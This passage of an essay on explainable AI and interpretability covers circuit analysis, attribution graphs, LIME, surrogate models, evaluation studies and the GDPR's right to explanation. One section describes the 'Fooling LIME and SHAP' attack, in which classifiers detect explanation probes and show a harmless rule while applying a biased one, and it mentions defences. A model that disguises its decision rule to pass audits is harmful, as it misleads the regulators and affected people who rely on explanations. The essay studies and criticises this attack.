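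So more than one algorithm can get a perfect score, even for a network with two hidden neurons. That is harmless here because the coarser algorithm only leaves out a detail that the finer one includes. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where the network represents each variable. To show that, researchers need constructive abstraction, a stricter notion that gives each variable its own block of the network.

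### From Dallas to Austin

Nobody can list the candidate algorithms for a large language model in advance. In 2025 Anthropic published a method that draws an attribution graph for a single prompt. The graph shows which features were active and how much each contributed to the others and to the output. The features come from a transcoder, a second network that researchers train to imitate some of the model's layers using many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

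A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one case, the model answered "Austin" to the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". It might have recalled this answer as a single stored fact or found the state first and then its capital.

The researchers grouped related features by hand. In the resulting graph, features for Dallas contribute to features for Texas. The Texas features, together with features for naming a capital, contribute to features that promote the word "Austin". The graph also contains a path from Dallas to Austin that skips Texas.

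To test this account, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and put in features for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". With features for Georgia, it answered "Atlanta". If the model had only stored a link from Dallas to Austin, replacing Texas should not have produced the right capital of another state.

The researchers reported that, by their own judgement, their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic's best replacement model, which uses the transcoder in place of the layers it imitates, gave the same output as the original model in about half of cases. For a single prompt, the researchers add correction terms that make the two models agree exactly, but the corrections are unexplained. The graphs also take as given which earlier words the model attends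 to, so they don't explain why it attends to them.

Anthropic's summary of the work, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, warns that some of what the graphs show may be an artefact of the tools. It also reports that people need a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic and four other organisations, have since replicated and extended the work.

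Even the Dallas graph is incomplete by Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard, which requires a chain without gaps. It is better to treat the graph as a mechanism sketch with one well-tested claim, that the model's answer on this prompt depends on an intermediate step about the state.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

Rival mechanistic explanations can pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such rivals in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They then used two strategies to look for rival explanations.

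In the first, they looked for a circuit and then interpreted it. They ran every possible circuit as a separate network and kept the 85 that always gave the right output. For each, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates (such as "and" and "or") that were consistent with the activations, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit.

The second strategy was to start from an algorithm and look for it in the network. Only two algorithms were tested, using interchange interventions, but both fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 different places.

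| | Hidden layers of 2 neurons | Hidden layers of 5 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit first: median number of explanations | 38 | 910,000 |
| Algorithm first: median number of explanations | 8 | 3,700 |

The numbers of possible algorithm placements and interpreted circuits grew quickly with the size of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the numbers but did not eliminate the problem of multiple explanations. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

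The count of 85 circuits somewhat overstates the problem, because it includes the whole network and counts a circuit with an unnecessary connection separately from the same circuit without it. Some of the other circuits come from redundancy. Suppose a third loan network has two copies of the "both flags present" neuron and refuses if either is active. A circuit with either copy alone reproduces every output. These two circuits are the same size, so preferring the smallest circuit does not decide between them.

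*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) works through a network with the same structure and shows that interventions on single components do distinguish between the circuits. If we force one copy to 1 for an applicant whom the network approves, the full network refuses her, but a circuit without that copy still predicts approval. Only the circuit with both copies matches the network. The example also shows how to apply Craver's test when parts duplicate each other. Switching off either copy alone changes nothing for the refused applicant, so we have to switch one on for an approved applicant to see that it belongs to the mechanism.

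Méloux and colleagues also found many explanations when they used interchange interventions, so richer interventions don't fully solve the problem. They consider two responses. One is to ask only that an explanation let us predict and control the model, in which case several may be good enough. The other is to look for a unique explanation using stricter criteria, such as accounting for every state of the network and justifying anything left out.

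Work from 2026 suggests that large models have the same problem:

- *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds non-uniqueness in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.
- *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour. A large network has so many sets of connections that some of them add up to nearly the same result, and a small difference does not matter when the model favours one answer by a clear margin.
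- *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that researchers can get a substantially different circuit by swapping in equivalent examples of the same concept, and offers a method with guarantees of stability.
- *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds that circuits made of large components are consistent but not specific to a behaviour, while circuits made of neurons are specific but not consistent.

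Differences between circuits would matter less if the circuits all did the same thing in different places, as the title *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* suggests. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested whether its own circuits were functionally interchangeable and found that they were not. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. It tested every subset of a reported group of neurons in three families of language models and found that alternatives were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

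*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) accepts that interpretations are not unique in order to be able to compare them. That is reasonable for comparing networks, but it is harder to reconcile with the view of Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who define explanatory faithfulness as a match with a network's ideal explanation, which they argue is unique.

### When the map does the work

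The loan networks were easy to test because each variable corresponded to particular neurons. A large network may spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers first transform the activations into new coordinates, some of which represent only that variable. They swap the values of those coordinates and then transform back. They usually allow only linear transformations, such as rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this.

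Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a limit the test is empty. Any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that solves the task, provided that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- every layer keeps different inputs distinct;
- every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output;
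- the network has enough room for the algorithm's steps, in the right order.

On one perverse account of the loan decision, the lender's network counts all three of the applicant's flags, subtracts her postcode flag, and refuses the loan if the result is 2. This algorithm gives the right output for everyone. If a lender's network met the four conditions, some transformation would align it perfectly with this algorithm. The applicant could then receive an explanation that uses her postcode in an intermediate step and passes every swap test.

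This is possible because a complicated enough transformation can compute any variable from a layer that preserves everything about the input, even a variable that the network itself never computes. After the swap, the transformation produces activations that make the network output the answer the algorithm requires.

The theorem shows only that such transformations exist, and Sutter and colleagues describe the ones it relies on as extreme overfitting. They therefore checked whether a transformation learned from data would work on new cases. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". They tested an algorithm with one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear, on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters.

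Only the larger models learned the task, but with a non-linear transformation the algorithm reached 100% accuracy on untrained models of every size, whose weights were still random. In a simpler task, which asks whether the objects match in both of two pairs or in neither, an algorithm reached over 80% on an untrained network. Another algorithm, which copied the first object, stayed near 50%, though Sutter and colleagues suspect that a more powerful transformation would have made it fit.

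A network with random weights has not learned an algorithm for completing sentences, so a perfect alignment score on such a network cannot be evidence of one. Linear transformations were a much better test because, on the 410-million-parameter model, they came close to perfect alignment only after the model had learned the task. The obvious precaution is to run the same search on an untrained copy of the network and discount whatever it finds there.

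But networks seem to store some information non-linearly, and a search limited to linear transformations would miss it. Such a search can also find variables that are not there. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps connect causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable researchers are looking for. With a slightly more expressive map, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

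Ayonrinde and Jaburi's notion of explanatory faithfulness involves the same choice. If an explanation has to supply the actual activations, it will contain so many numbers that few people will be able to follow it. If it may use its own variables, the definition also needs to specify which translations into activations are allowed, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi's does not.

### What the parts are

Researchers also disagree about what a network's parts are. Early studies of image models raised doubts about interpreting single neurons. In the best-known example, one neuron responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. If so, neurons are the wrong parts, and researchers have to find the right ones another way. In one Anthropic study that Rabiza describes,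 researchers used a second network to break a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. A person who did not know which were features and which were neurons found the features much easier to interpret.

Williams and colleagues note that the second network's settings affect how many features it finds and how finely it divides them, and that there is no principled way to choose among the results. They conclude that searching for one true decomposition may be a mistake, and that researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

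Cammarata, who had helped find the curve detectors, argued in October 2026 that researchers had misread the original evidence. On this account, the last layers of InceptionV1 looked incoherent because the architecture overloaded them, and weak tools added to the problem. Later architectures, designed to help deep networks learn, removed most of it. With these changes, and the same training data and model size, 99–100% of neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. Cammarata concludes that researchers can study a network's own neurons and circuits directly, without first untangling them.

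In November 2026 Shone and Dunlap, working at Anthropic, reached a similar view of language models. One neuron in a Llama model is active both for a question about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron has two unrelated jobs, but in both cases its output adds "John". They also found that a neuron's contribution keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, and that the many neurons behind a single fact mostly represent concepts related to it. In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they report that neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do.

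Readable neurons could still be too numerous for anyone to follow. Tigges and colleagues tested this on one model by keeping only the most active neurons for each token (a word or piece of a word). With 320 of 4,096 neurons, the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, allowing the same rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, and in the Gemma 3 family that share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models needed more neurons per token, with the largest Gemma 3 model using about twenty times as many as the smallest.

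These results limit what follows from Cammarata's claim but do not contradict it, since the claim is about whether each neuron makes sense, not how many neurons a prediction takes. An explanation built from neurons has an advantage over an attribution graph because its parts belong to the model itself, not to a second network trained to imitate it. It also seems able to capture the same kind of reasoning. According to *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons that encode the intermediate step in getting from a city to its state's capital, and changed the model's answer by steering them. But Méloux and colleagues also built their 85 circuits out of neurons, so we could understand every neuron and still not know which circuit explains an output.

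## Understanding, and whether an explanation must be true of the model

Páez proposes that methods for explaining models should aim at understanding instead of searching for the one true explanation of an output. People show their understanding by what they can then do.

The idea that understanding is an ability comes from philosophers of science. In Henk de Regt's example, a student who says global warming happens "because of the increase in carbon dioxide" knows the cause but does not yet understand why it happens. To understand that, the student needs a model of the climate that includes the greenhouse effect, and the skill to use it. Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski equate understanding with the ability to draw correct conclusions about what would happen if things were different. We can test whether the refused applicant has this ability by asking her what the loan model would return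 for someone whose only flag is a missed payment.

These philosophers disagree about factivity, the requirement that an explanation must be true. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski accept it, since someone who draws false conclusions about what would have happened presumably doesn't understand. De Regt asks only that people can work with a theory and that it is consistent and fits the evidence. Páez sides with De Regt and holds that a surrogate (a simpler model fitted to imitate a complex one) can be "true enough", in Catherine Elgin's phrase, if it behaves like the original in the respects that matter to its user. He prefers surrogates that cover the whole model, such as small decision trees, because a reader can follow the other branches and see what would have led to a different output.

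### Why this and not that

What people need to understand a decision also depends on what they are asking. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) quotes Bas van Fraassen's view that explanation is "a three-term relation between theory, fact, and context". Part of the context is the alternative the person has in mind. Tim Miller brought this point to AI in 2019, arguing from social science research that people usually want to know why one thing happened rather than a particular alternative.

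The refused applicant had two counterfactuals that were equally near under the distance formula, but a contrast with another applicant can determine which one answers her question. If she asks why the lender refused her but approved her sister, who also has a low income, the answer is her missed payment. If she asks why it approved a colleague who also missed a payment but earns more, the answer is her low income.

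Juan Durán objects that this confuses the act of giving an explanation with what makes something an explanation. In *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, Knoks and Raleigh agree and think the criticism applies to Miller. The loan model supports them to some extent. Both answers are correct because of the same rule, and the applicant's question only determines which part of the rule she needs to hear. So tailoring an explanation to its audience doesn't require saying anything false. The dispute over factivity is about methods that go further and replace the original model with a different one.

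### How LIME builds its stand-in

The best-known of these methods is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed to work on any model. It explains one output at a time:

1. Describe the case by parts that a person can recognise, such as the words in a text or patches of an image.
2. Create many variants of the case by removing some of the parts.
3. Run the original model on every variant.
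4. Give each variant a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original case.
5. Fit a linear model, which just adds up a score for each part, to the original model's outputs. Limit it to a few parts so that people can read it.

The fit minimises

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))², with π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²)

where f is the original model, g is the linear one, D is the distance between variant z and the case, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

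We can do this by hand for the refused applicant. Her record has three flags, so there are eight variants, counting the original. Suppose that each removed flag halves a variant's weight. The best-fitting linear model is then

g = −0.44 + 0.67 × (low income) + 0.67 × (missed payment) + 0 × (postcode)

| Flags left on her record (with or without the postcode) | Loan model (1 = refuse) | LIME's linear model |
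|---|---|---|
| Low income and missed payment | 1 | 0.89 |
| Low income only | 0 | 0.22 |
| Missed payment only | 0 | 0.22 |
| Neither | 0 | −0.44 |

If we read anything above 0.5 as a refusal, the linear model gets all eight variants right. It also correctly ignores the postcode. But it adds up penalties, whereas the loan model checks whether two flags are both present.

Under the stricter rule that refuses anyone with either flag, the same procedure gives 0.33 for low income, 0.33 for the missed payment and 0 for the postcode. A bar chart of relative importance, a common way to present LIME's results, would look the same for both rules. Yet the applicant could reverse the refusal by removing one flag under the first rule and would have to remove both under the stricter one.

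Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear model if the original is highly non-linear even close to the case being explained. The choice of parts also limits what LIME can explain. If a model calls every sepia-toned photo "retro", no list of image patches can explain why. When a case has too many parts to try every combination, LIME has to sample combinations, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty in LIME's results.

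To check whether LIME's explanations are faithful to the model, Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to classifiers simple enough that they knew which features each one used, at most ten per case. LIME recovered more than 90% of those features. This is good evidence that LIME can find the features a model uses, at least in simple models, but the test did not measure whether LIME shows how the model combines them.

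### The case for models people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, thinks this approach is a mistake when a decision can seriously harm someone. "Explanations must be wrong", Rudin argues, because a surrogate that matched the original model everywhere could replace it. A surrogate that agrees with a model 90% of the time is wrong about a tenth of cases, and a person who receives an explanation can't tell whether her case is one of them.

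Even a surrogate that matches a model's outputs can misrepresent how the model reaches them. Models that predict reoffending typically use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate could imitate such a model quite well with a rule based on race, even though the model never uses race. In Rudin's view, the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a risk tool that US courts use, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. The rule "refuse when there is a missed payment and a high-default postcode" has the same defect, because the loan model ignores the postcode. Rudin would call such a rule a summary of predictions, which seems accurate.

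However, the claim that explanations must be wrong is too broad. It holds for surrogates that are supposed to replace a model, but an explanation can be incomplete without being false. "The model never uses your postcode" can be entirely true of a model, though it isn't enough to reproduce the model's decisions. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, go further than Rudin and build the conclusion into their definitions. They reason that if a surrogate were clearly faithful, the original would no longer count as a black box, so any surrogate for a black box is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. This follows from their definition of a black box and doesn't show how far a given surrogate departs from its model.

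Rudin's positive proposal does not depend on that argument. It is to use models that people can read in the first place. An algorithm called CORELS searches for the list of rules that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ at 0.01, CORELS keeps a rule only if it improves accuracy by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County in Florida, it found a list that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. This list is about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Longer forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

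The comparison shows that courts don't need a secret formula, but it isn't evidence that short rules can match a neural network, because Rudin also reports that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that people could probably read it if its owner published it. Rudin's work on New York's electrical grid is more relevant. In that project, different algorithms varied in accuracy by at most 1% on the same data, and being able to interpret the results helped the team find errors in the data and improve their predictions.

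Páez's own example of a useful surrogate also supports Rudin's position. It is a set of short decision lists for estimating the risk of stroke, but these lists predict strokes directly, about as well as some more complex methods, so a hospital could use them on their own.

Rudin suggests forbidding black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists, or at least requiring companies that sell black boxes to report how well readable models perform. This seems sensible for a lender with a table of meaningful features. It is less helpful for images or language, where many developers see a large advantage in neural networks, as Fleisher (2022) notes in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*.

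### False models that teach something

Fleisher defends surrogates by comparing them to models in science. This defense is a response to what Fleisher calls the rationalization objection, that a surrogate probably gives no significant understanding because it computes a different function from the original and sometimes gives a different output. Fleisher accepts both premises but denies that the conclusion follows.

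The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they never attracted one another, which is false. Students who learn it still come to understand something about why a sealed container's pressure rises when it gets hotter. Biologists explain why vampire bats share food with hungry neighbours using a model in which the population is infinite and reproduces asexually. Philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods idealisations. Fleisher lists three benefits that help to distinguish them from plain mistakes, and finds all three in LIME:

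- They make the model simple enough to grasp. (A linear model is much simpler than a network.)
- They flag what makes no difference, by setting it to an obviously unrealistic value such as zero. (LIME greys out the unimportant parts of an image.)
- They direct attention to the causal pattern that people care about. (LIME looks at small changes, which applicants are more likely to be able to make.)

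But the misleading rule about missed payments and postcodes has much the same features. It is simple, it leaves out income as if income made no difference, and it directs attention to two facts about the applicant. Fleisher says the three signs are only defeasible evidence and a model must also fit the facts, but a rule that is right for 92% of applicants seems to fit them fairly well. The rule is disqualified because income does make a difference and the postcode does not, which we know only because we can see the loan model.

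Knoks and Raleigh make a similar point about networks. They lean towards Fleisher's side and do not object in principle to simplified models of a network. But they argue that a physicist who uses the ideal gas law knows what it leaves out and roughly when that will matter, while someone who uses a surrogate for a network usually knows neither. Fleisher replies that scientists are often in this position. For example, they have no access to the evolution of bats except through models.

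People who study networks have an advantage over biologists because they can run a network on any input and compare its output with the surrogate's. This comparison is important because it often lets them test whether a simplification is harmless.

### When a short answer is enough

Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, defends incomplete explanations by comparing models with officials. When a council bans tall buildings, people want to know the two or three considerations that decided the vote, stated as beliefs and aims. They don't ask for scans of the councillors' brains. Zerilli argues that if this kind of explanation is enough to judge a human decision, it should normally be enough to judge a machine's. The explanation needs to be brief and to let people predict the system's outputs much better than chance, but it doesn't have to match what happens inside the system.

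Zerilli borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which treats a system as if it had beliefs and desires when that makes it easier to predict. For example, we can predict a chess program's moves by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules, without deciding whether it really wants anything.

In reply to Rudin's example about race, Zerilli grants that an explanation citing race would be somewhat misleading if the model used only age and criminal history. Zerilli argues that it would still be valuable if it predicted the scores accurately, because it would pick up a real correlation. Post-hoc explanations may well mislead people, Zerilli adds, but not because they are idealised or imperfectly faithful.

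The weak step in Zerilli's argument is from prediction to reasons. Zerilli grants that an explanation must cite factors that were "in fact operative", but then treats these as the factors from which we could reliably predict the outcome. A factor can help predict an outcome without influencing it. Together with the missed payment, the postcode predicts refusals well, but it has no influence on any of them. Someone who relied on it would not understand the model by Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's standard, because they could forecast the lender's decisions about many applicants and still be wrong about what would happen if one of them moved house.

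Zerilli accepts that some cases call for more. One is a malfunction that engineers may be unable to repair without looking inside the model. Another is a correlation that nobody can interpret. Doctors can explain why a model might link asthma to a higher recovery rate among pneumonia patients, because they treat patients with asthma more aggressively. But other correlations may have no known explanation, and then even a detailed account of the model may not show a reviewer whether to trust it.

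### Three tests that embarrassed the methods

Fleisher concedes that many current explanations may not be well supported, whatever is possible in principle. This doubt rests mainly on three papers from 2018 to 2022.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, tested maps that highlight the parts of an image that matter to a classifier. The researchers replaced some or all of a trained network's weights with random ones and compared the maps before and after. Random weights erase what the network learned, so a map that hardly changes can't be showing what it learned. In a second test, they compared maps from networks trained on correct labels with maps from networks trained on shuffled ones. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review of such methods, those that failed included Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM,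 which had done well on other measures.

Schuster and Boge describe this as a failure of most saliency maps, but later work reports more favourable results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) compared eight methods and found that all those that leave the network's gradients unmodified react to random weights. For one of them, Integrated Gradients, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell close to zero as soon as the last layer was randomised. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the test's result also depends on the images. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed. The test remains in use as a minimum requirement. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for instance, applied it to the maps of a new image classifier and found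 little similarity after randomisation, which is the desired result.

The second paper, *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019), is about deliberate deception. Both methods run a model on artificial variants of a case, which often look unlike real records. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built classifiers that detect the difference. These classifiers apply a biased rule to real records, for example deciding by race, but switch to a harmless rule for artificial ones, so the explanation describes the harmless rule. One of the datasets came from COMPAS.

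Suppose a lender with a long application form did this, refusing everyone from a high-default postcode but applying the original loan rule to artificial records. LIME would again return 0.67, 0.67 and 0 for income, missed payment and postcode. Its own faithfulness check would miss the problem, because it uses the same artificial records. But an auditor who compared the original rule with the lender's real decisions would find agreement on only 620 of every 1,000 applicants. The attack also limits Zerilli's argument. Zerilli assumes good faith because simple predictive systems have no ulterior motives, but the owners of those systems may have them.

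Researchers were still looking for defences against the same attack on LIME and SHAP in 2025 (*SHLIME*). Checking an explanation against real decisions is a simple precaution, but an applicant who sees only her own refusal cannot do this.

The third paper, *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), by Krishna and colleagues, named a problem practitioners already knew about. 84% of the data scientists interviewed said they encountered conflicting explanations in their everyday work. The researchers also devised ways to measure disagreement, and found no established principle for deciding which explanation to believe.

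Explanation methods can give different results for the same decision without any of them being wrong. The figures for the refused applicant are all correct, but they differ: interventional Shapley values rank the missed payment above low income (0.45 against 0.35), LIME gives them equal weight, and conditional Shapley values also give the postcode 0.09. Shapley values compare her with the population, in which missed payments are rarer than low incomes, while LIME compares her with slightly altered versions of herself. If a report calls all these figures "importance", the reader has to guess which comparison produced each one.

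*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. That would spare users some confusion, but agreement is useful evidence that the explanations are right mainly when the model wasn't trained for it. A developer who trains for agreement therefore can no longer use disagreement as a warning that an explanation may be wrong.

### What people can do with explanations

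If understanding is an ability, the natural test is to give people explanations and see what they can do with them. Researchers often skip this test. Páez cites a 2021 survey by Keane and colleagues in which only 36 of 117 papers evaluating counterfactual explanations (31%) included a user study.

The studies Páez cites mostly suggest that explanations do little to help people predict a model's decisions. In the experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, neither rules nor counterfactual cases helped people predict new decisions. In 2020 Alqaraawi and colleagues showed people saliency maps for an image classifier and asked them to predict its output on new images. The maps gave "very limited help".

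Ribeiro and colleagues had better results in 2016 with a different task, spotting a bad model. They trained a classifier on 20 photos to tell wolves from huskies, choosing the photos so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, first without explanations and then with explanations from LIME.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
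|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Fleisher and Zerilli both use this case to show what LIME can reveal, though the researchers had planted the flaw. The result for snow is still impressive. The fall in trust is harder to interpret because the students judged only a bad classifier, so explanations that made people suspicious of every model would have produced the same fall.

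A second experiment avoids that problem by asking people to choose between two classifiers. One sorted newsgroup posts into Christian and atheist ones with 94.0% accuracy, but it relied on accidental clues such as the word "Posting" and was only 57.3% accurate on web pages about religion. The other, trained after the researchers had removed many of those clues, scored 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the web pages. Anyone who looked only at accuracy on the posts would have picked the classifier that did worse on the web pages. People with no training in machine learning, 100 for each kind of explanation, were good at picking the better one, and they did better with LIME than with a simpler method that looks for words whose removal changes the prediction.

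In an older study that Páez also cites, by Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009), people understood a system better and trusted it more when they saw the rules of a decision tree than when they saw counterfactual explanations.

These results are fairly consistent. Explanations can help people notice which features a model uses, and someone who knows that snow is irrelevant can then reject a model that uses it to identify wolves. Predicting outputs also requires knowing how the features combine, which a highlighted image or a bar chart doesn't show. But the evidence is getting old. In 2026, Afroogh and colleagues still cited a review by Hoffman of 34 systems published between 2019 and 2021. Hoffman found that most gave shallow explanations, and that the kind that helped users most, in which the system and the user adapt to each other, was the rarest.

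### Telling a harmless simplification from a misleading one

Schuster and Boge propose two criteria for deciding which explanations deserve trust. They note that, for most networks, nobody has the correct explanation to compare with, but researchers can check whether explanations stay the same when they should and change when they should.

The first criterion, explanation method robustness, applies to a single method. For two cases z₁ and z₂ (each an input with its output) and their explanations X(z₁) and X(z₂), it requires that

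- if z₁ and z₂ differ by less than ε, then X(z₁) and X(z₂) differ by less than δ;
- if z₁ and z₂ differ by more than ε′, then X(z₁) and X(z₂) differ by more than δ′.

The researcher sets the four thresholds to suit the context. The same conditions apply to whole models, so similar models should get similar explanations and different models different ones. Schuster and Boge allow some exceptions, since the same explanation can occasionally fit different cases.

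The second criterion, explanatory robustness, compares methods that have the same goal. They should agree about the same case or model, and should not go on agreeing when the cases or models are different. Schuster and Boge use the criteria to sort several known failures:

| Finding | Requirement it violates |
|---|---|
| Some saliency maps barely change when the weights are random | Different models, different explanations |
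| Shifting every input by a constant changes some saliency maps but not the predictions | Similar cases, similar explanations |
| In an example of Rudin's, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on one photo look almost the same | Different cases, different explanations |
| LIME and SHAP often disagree | Different methods, same explanation |

The criteria also reveal the problem with LIME's bar chart. The loan rule and the stricter rule reject different people, but their charts of relative importance are identical. Printing the actual scores (0.67 against 0.33) would distinguish the rules, though few applicants would understand what the difference meant.

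Schuster and Boge accept that passing both criteria is not enough. If a lender's disguise misled LIME and SHAP in the same way, their explanations would match but both be wrong. Schuster and Boge also leave open how often explanations that pass are correct. Researchers could measure this on models whose workings they already know, as Ribeiro and colleagues did.

A more direct test is to ask what an explanation implies about changes to the input, and then run the model on the changed input. The rule about missed payments and postcodes implies that removing the applicant's postcode flag would get her the loan, but running the model without the flag shows that it would not. LIME's chart passes this test because it gives the postcode a score of zero, but it doesn't show whether removing one of the other two flags would be enough. So the same simplification can be harmless to a regulator checking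 whether the lender uses postcodes and misleading to an applicant deciding what to fix.

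## What legal rights to explanation ask for

A regulator checking whether a model uses postcodes and an applicant deciding what to fix need different explanations, and legislators have had to decide who gets which. Three European laws and one American law matter most for an applicant like the one the lender refused.

| Law | Who owes the explanation | When | What it must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
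| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15(1)(h) | The organisation responsible for a fully automated decision | On request | The logic involved, and the decision's significance and consequences |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The lender | On request, if its credit check involves automated processing | The credit check, including its logic, its risks and its effect on the decision |
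| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation that uses a high-risk AI system to decide | On request, unless other EU law already gives the right | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B (US) | The lender | After a refusal, either automatically or on request | The specific principal reasons |

### Whether the GDPR created a right at all

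Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, protects people from decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. When a contract or consent makes the decision lawful, the person can still demand human intervention, give her view and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) lets her ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

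Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the GDPR created a right to explanation. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote in 2016 that it would. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that it would not. They pointed out that the phrase "an explanation of the decision" appears only in Recital 71, part of the law's non-binding preamble, and argued that Article 15 requires only a general description of the system, which a company could write before deciding anyone's case. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered that information is "meaningful", as Article 15 requires, only if people can use it to exercise their other rights, such as the right to contest a decision.

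For the loan model the dispute hardly matters, because a general description of its rule and the applicant's own record are enough to derive her refusal. But with a large network, a company could describe the system in general terms and still leave each applicant with no idea how it decided her case.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) took up the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing insufficient. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) adds that her credit score was in fact good.

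An Austrian court found, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give the customer either meaningful information about the logic involved or an adequate reason for withholding it. But the court that had to enforce this decision did not know what the company had to hand over, so it asked the CJEU.

Paragraph 66 of the judgment entitles a person to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach a specific result, such as a credit profile (quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*). The explanation must enable her to understand which of her data the company used and how, and to challenge the decision. This largely settles the earlier dispute, because a general description written in advance can't show what the company did with her own data.

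The Court also held that handing over an algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm is not a concise and intelligible explanation. According to the headnotes in *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a full description of every step is not enough either. A calculation from a network's weights, which Erasmus and colleagues count as an explanation, would therefore fail until the company put it in a form the customer could follow. But the Court does not object to derivations as such, so the three-line derivation of the applicant's refusal would probably pass because it is short and clear.

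According to the press release, a company could meet the Court's standard by telling people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. Wachter and colleagues proposed something similar in 2017, though the Court only suggests it. A single counterfactual would often fall short of the Court's main requirement, because it may leave out some of the data the company used.

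The words "actually applied" exclude explanations that merely predict well. The rule about missed payments and postcodes fails because the lender never applied it. Surrogates in general seem to have the same problem, since each describes a procedure other than the one that produced the decision. Páez's standard of "true enough" is therefore probably too weak for this right. A lender can still leave things out, as long as what it tells her about the procedure is true.

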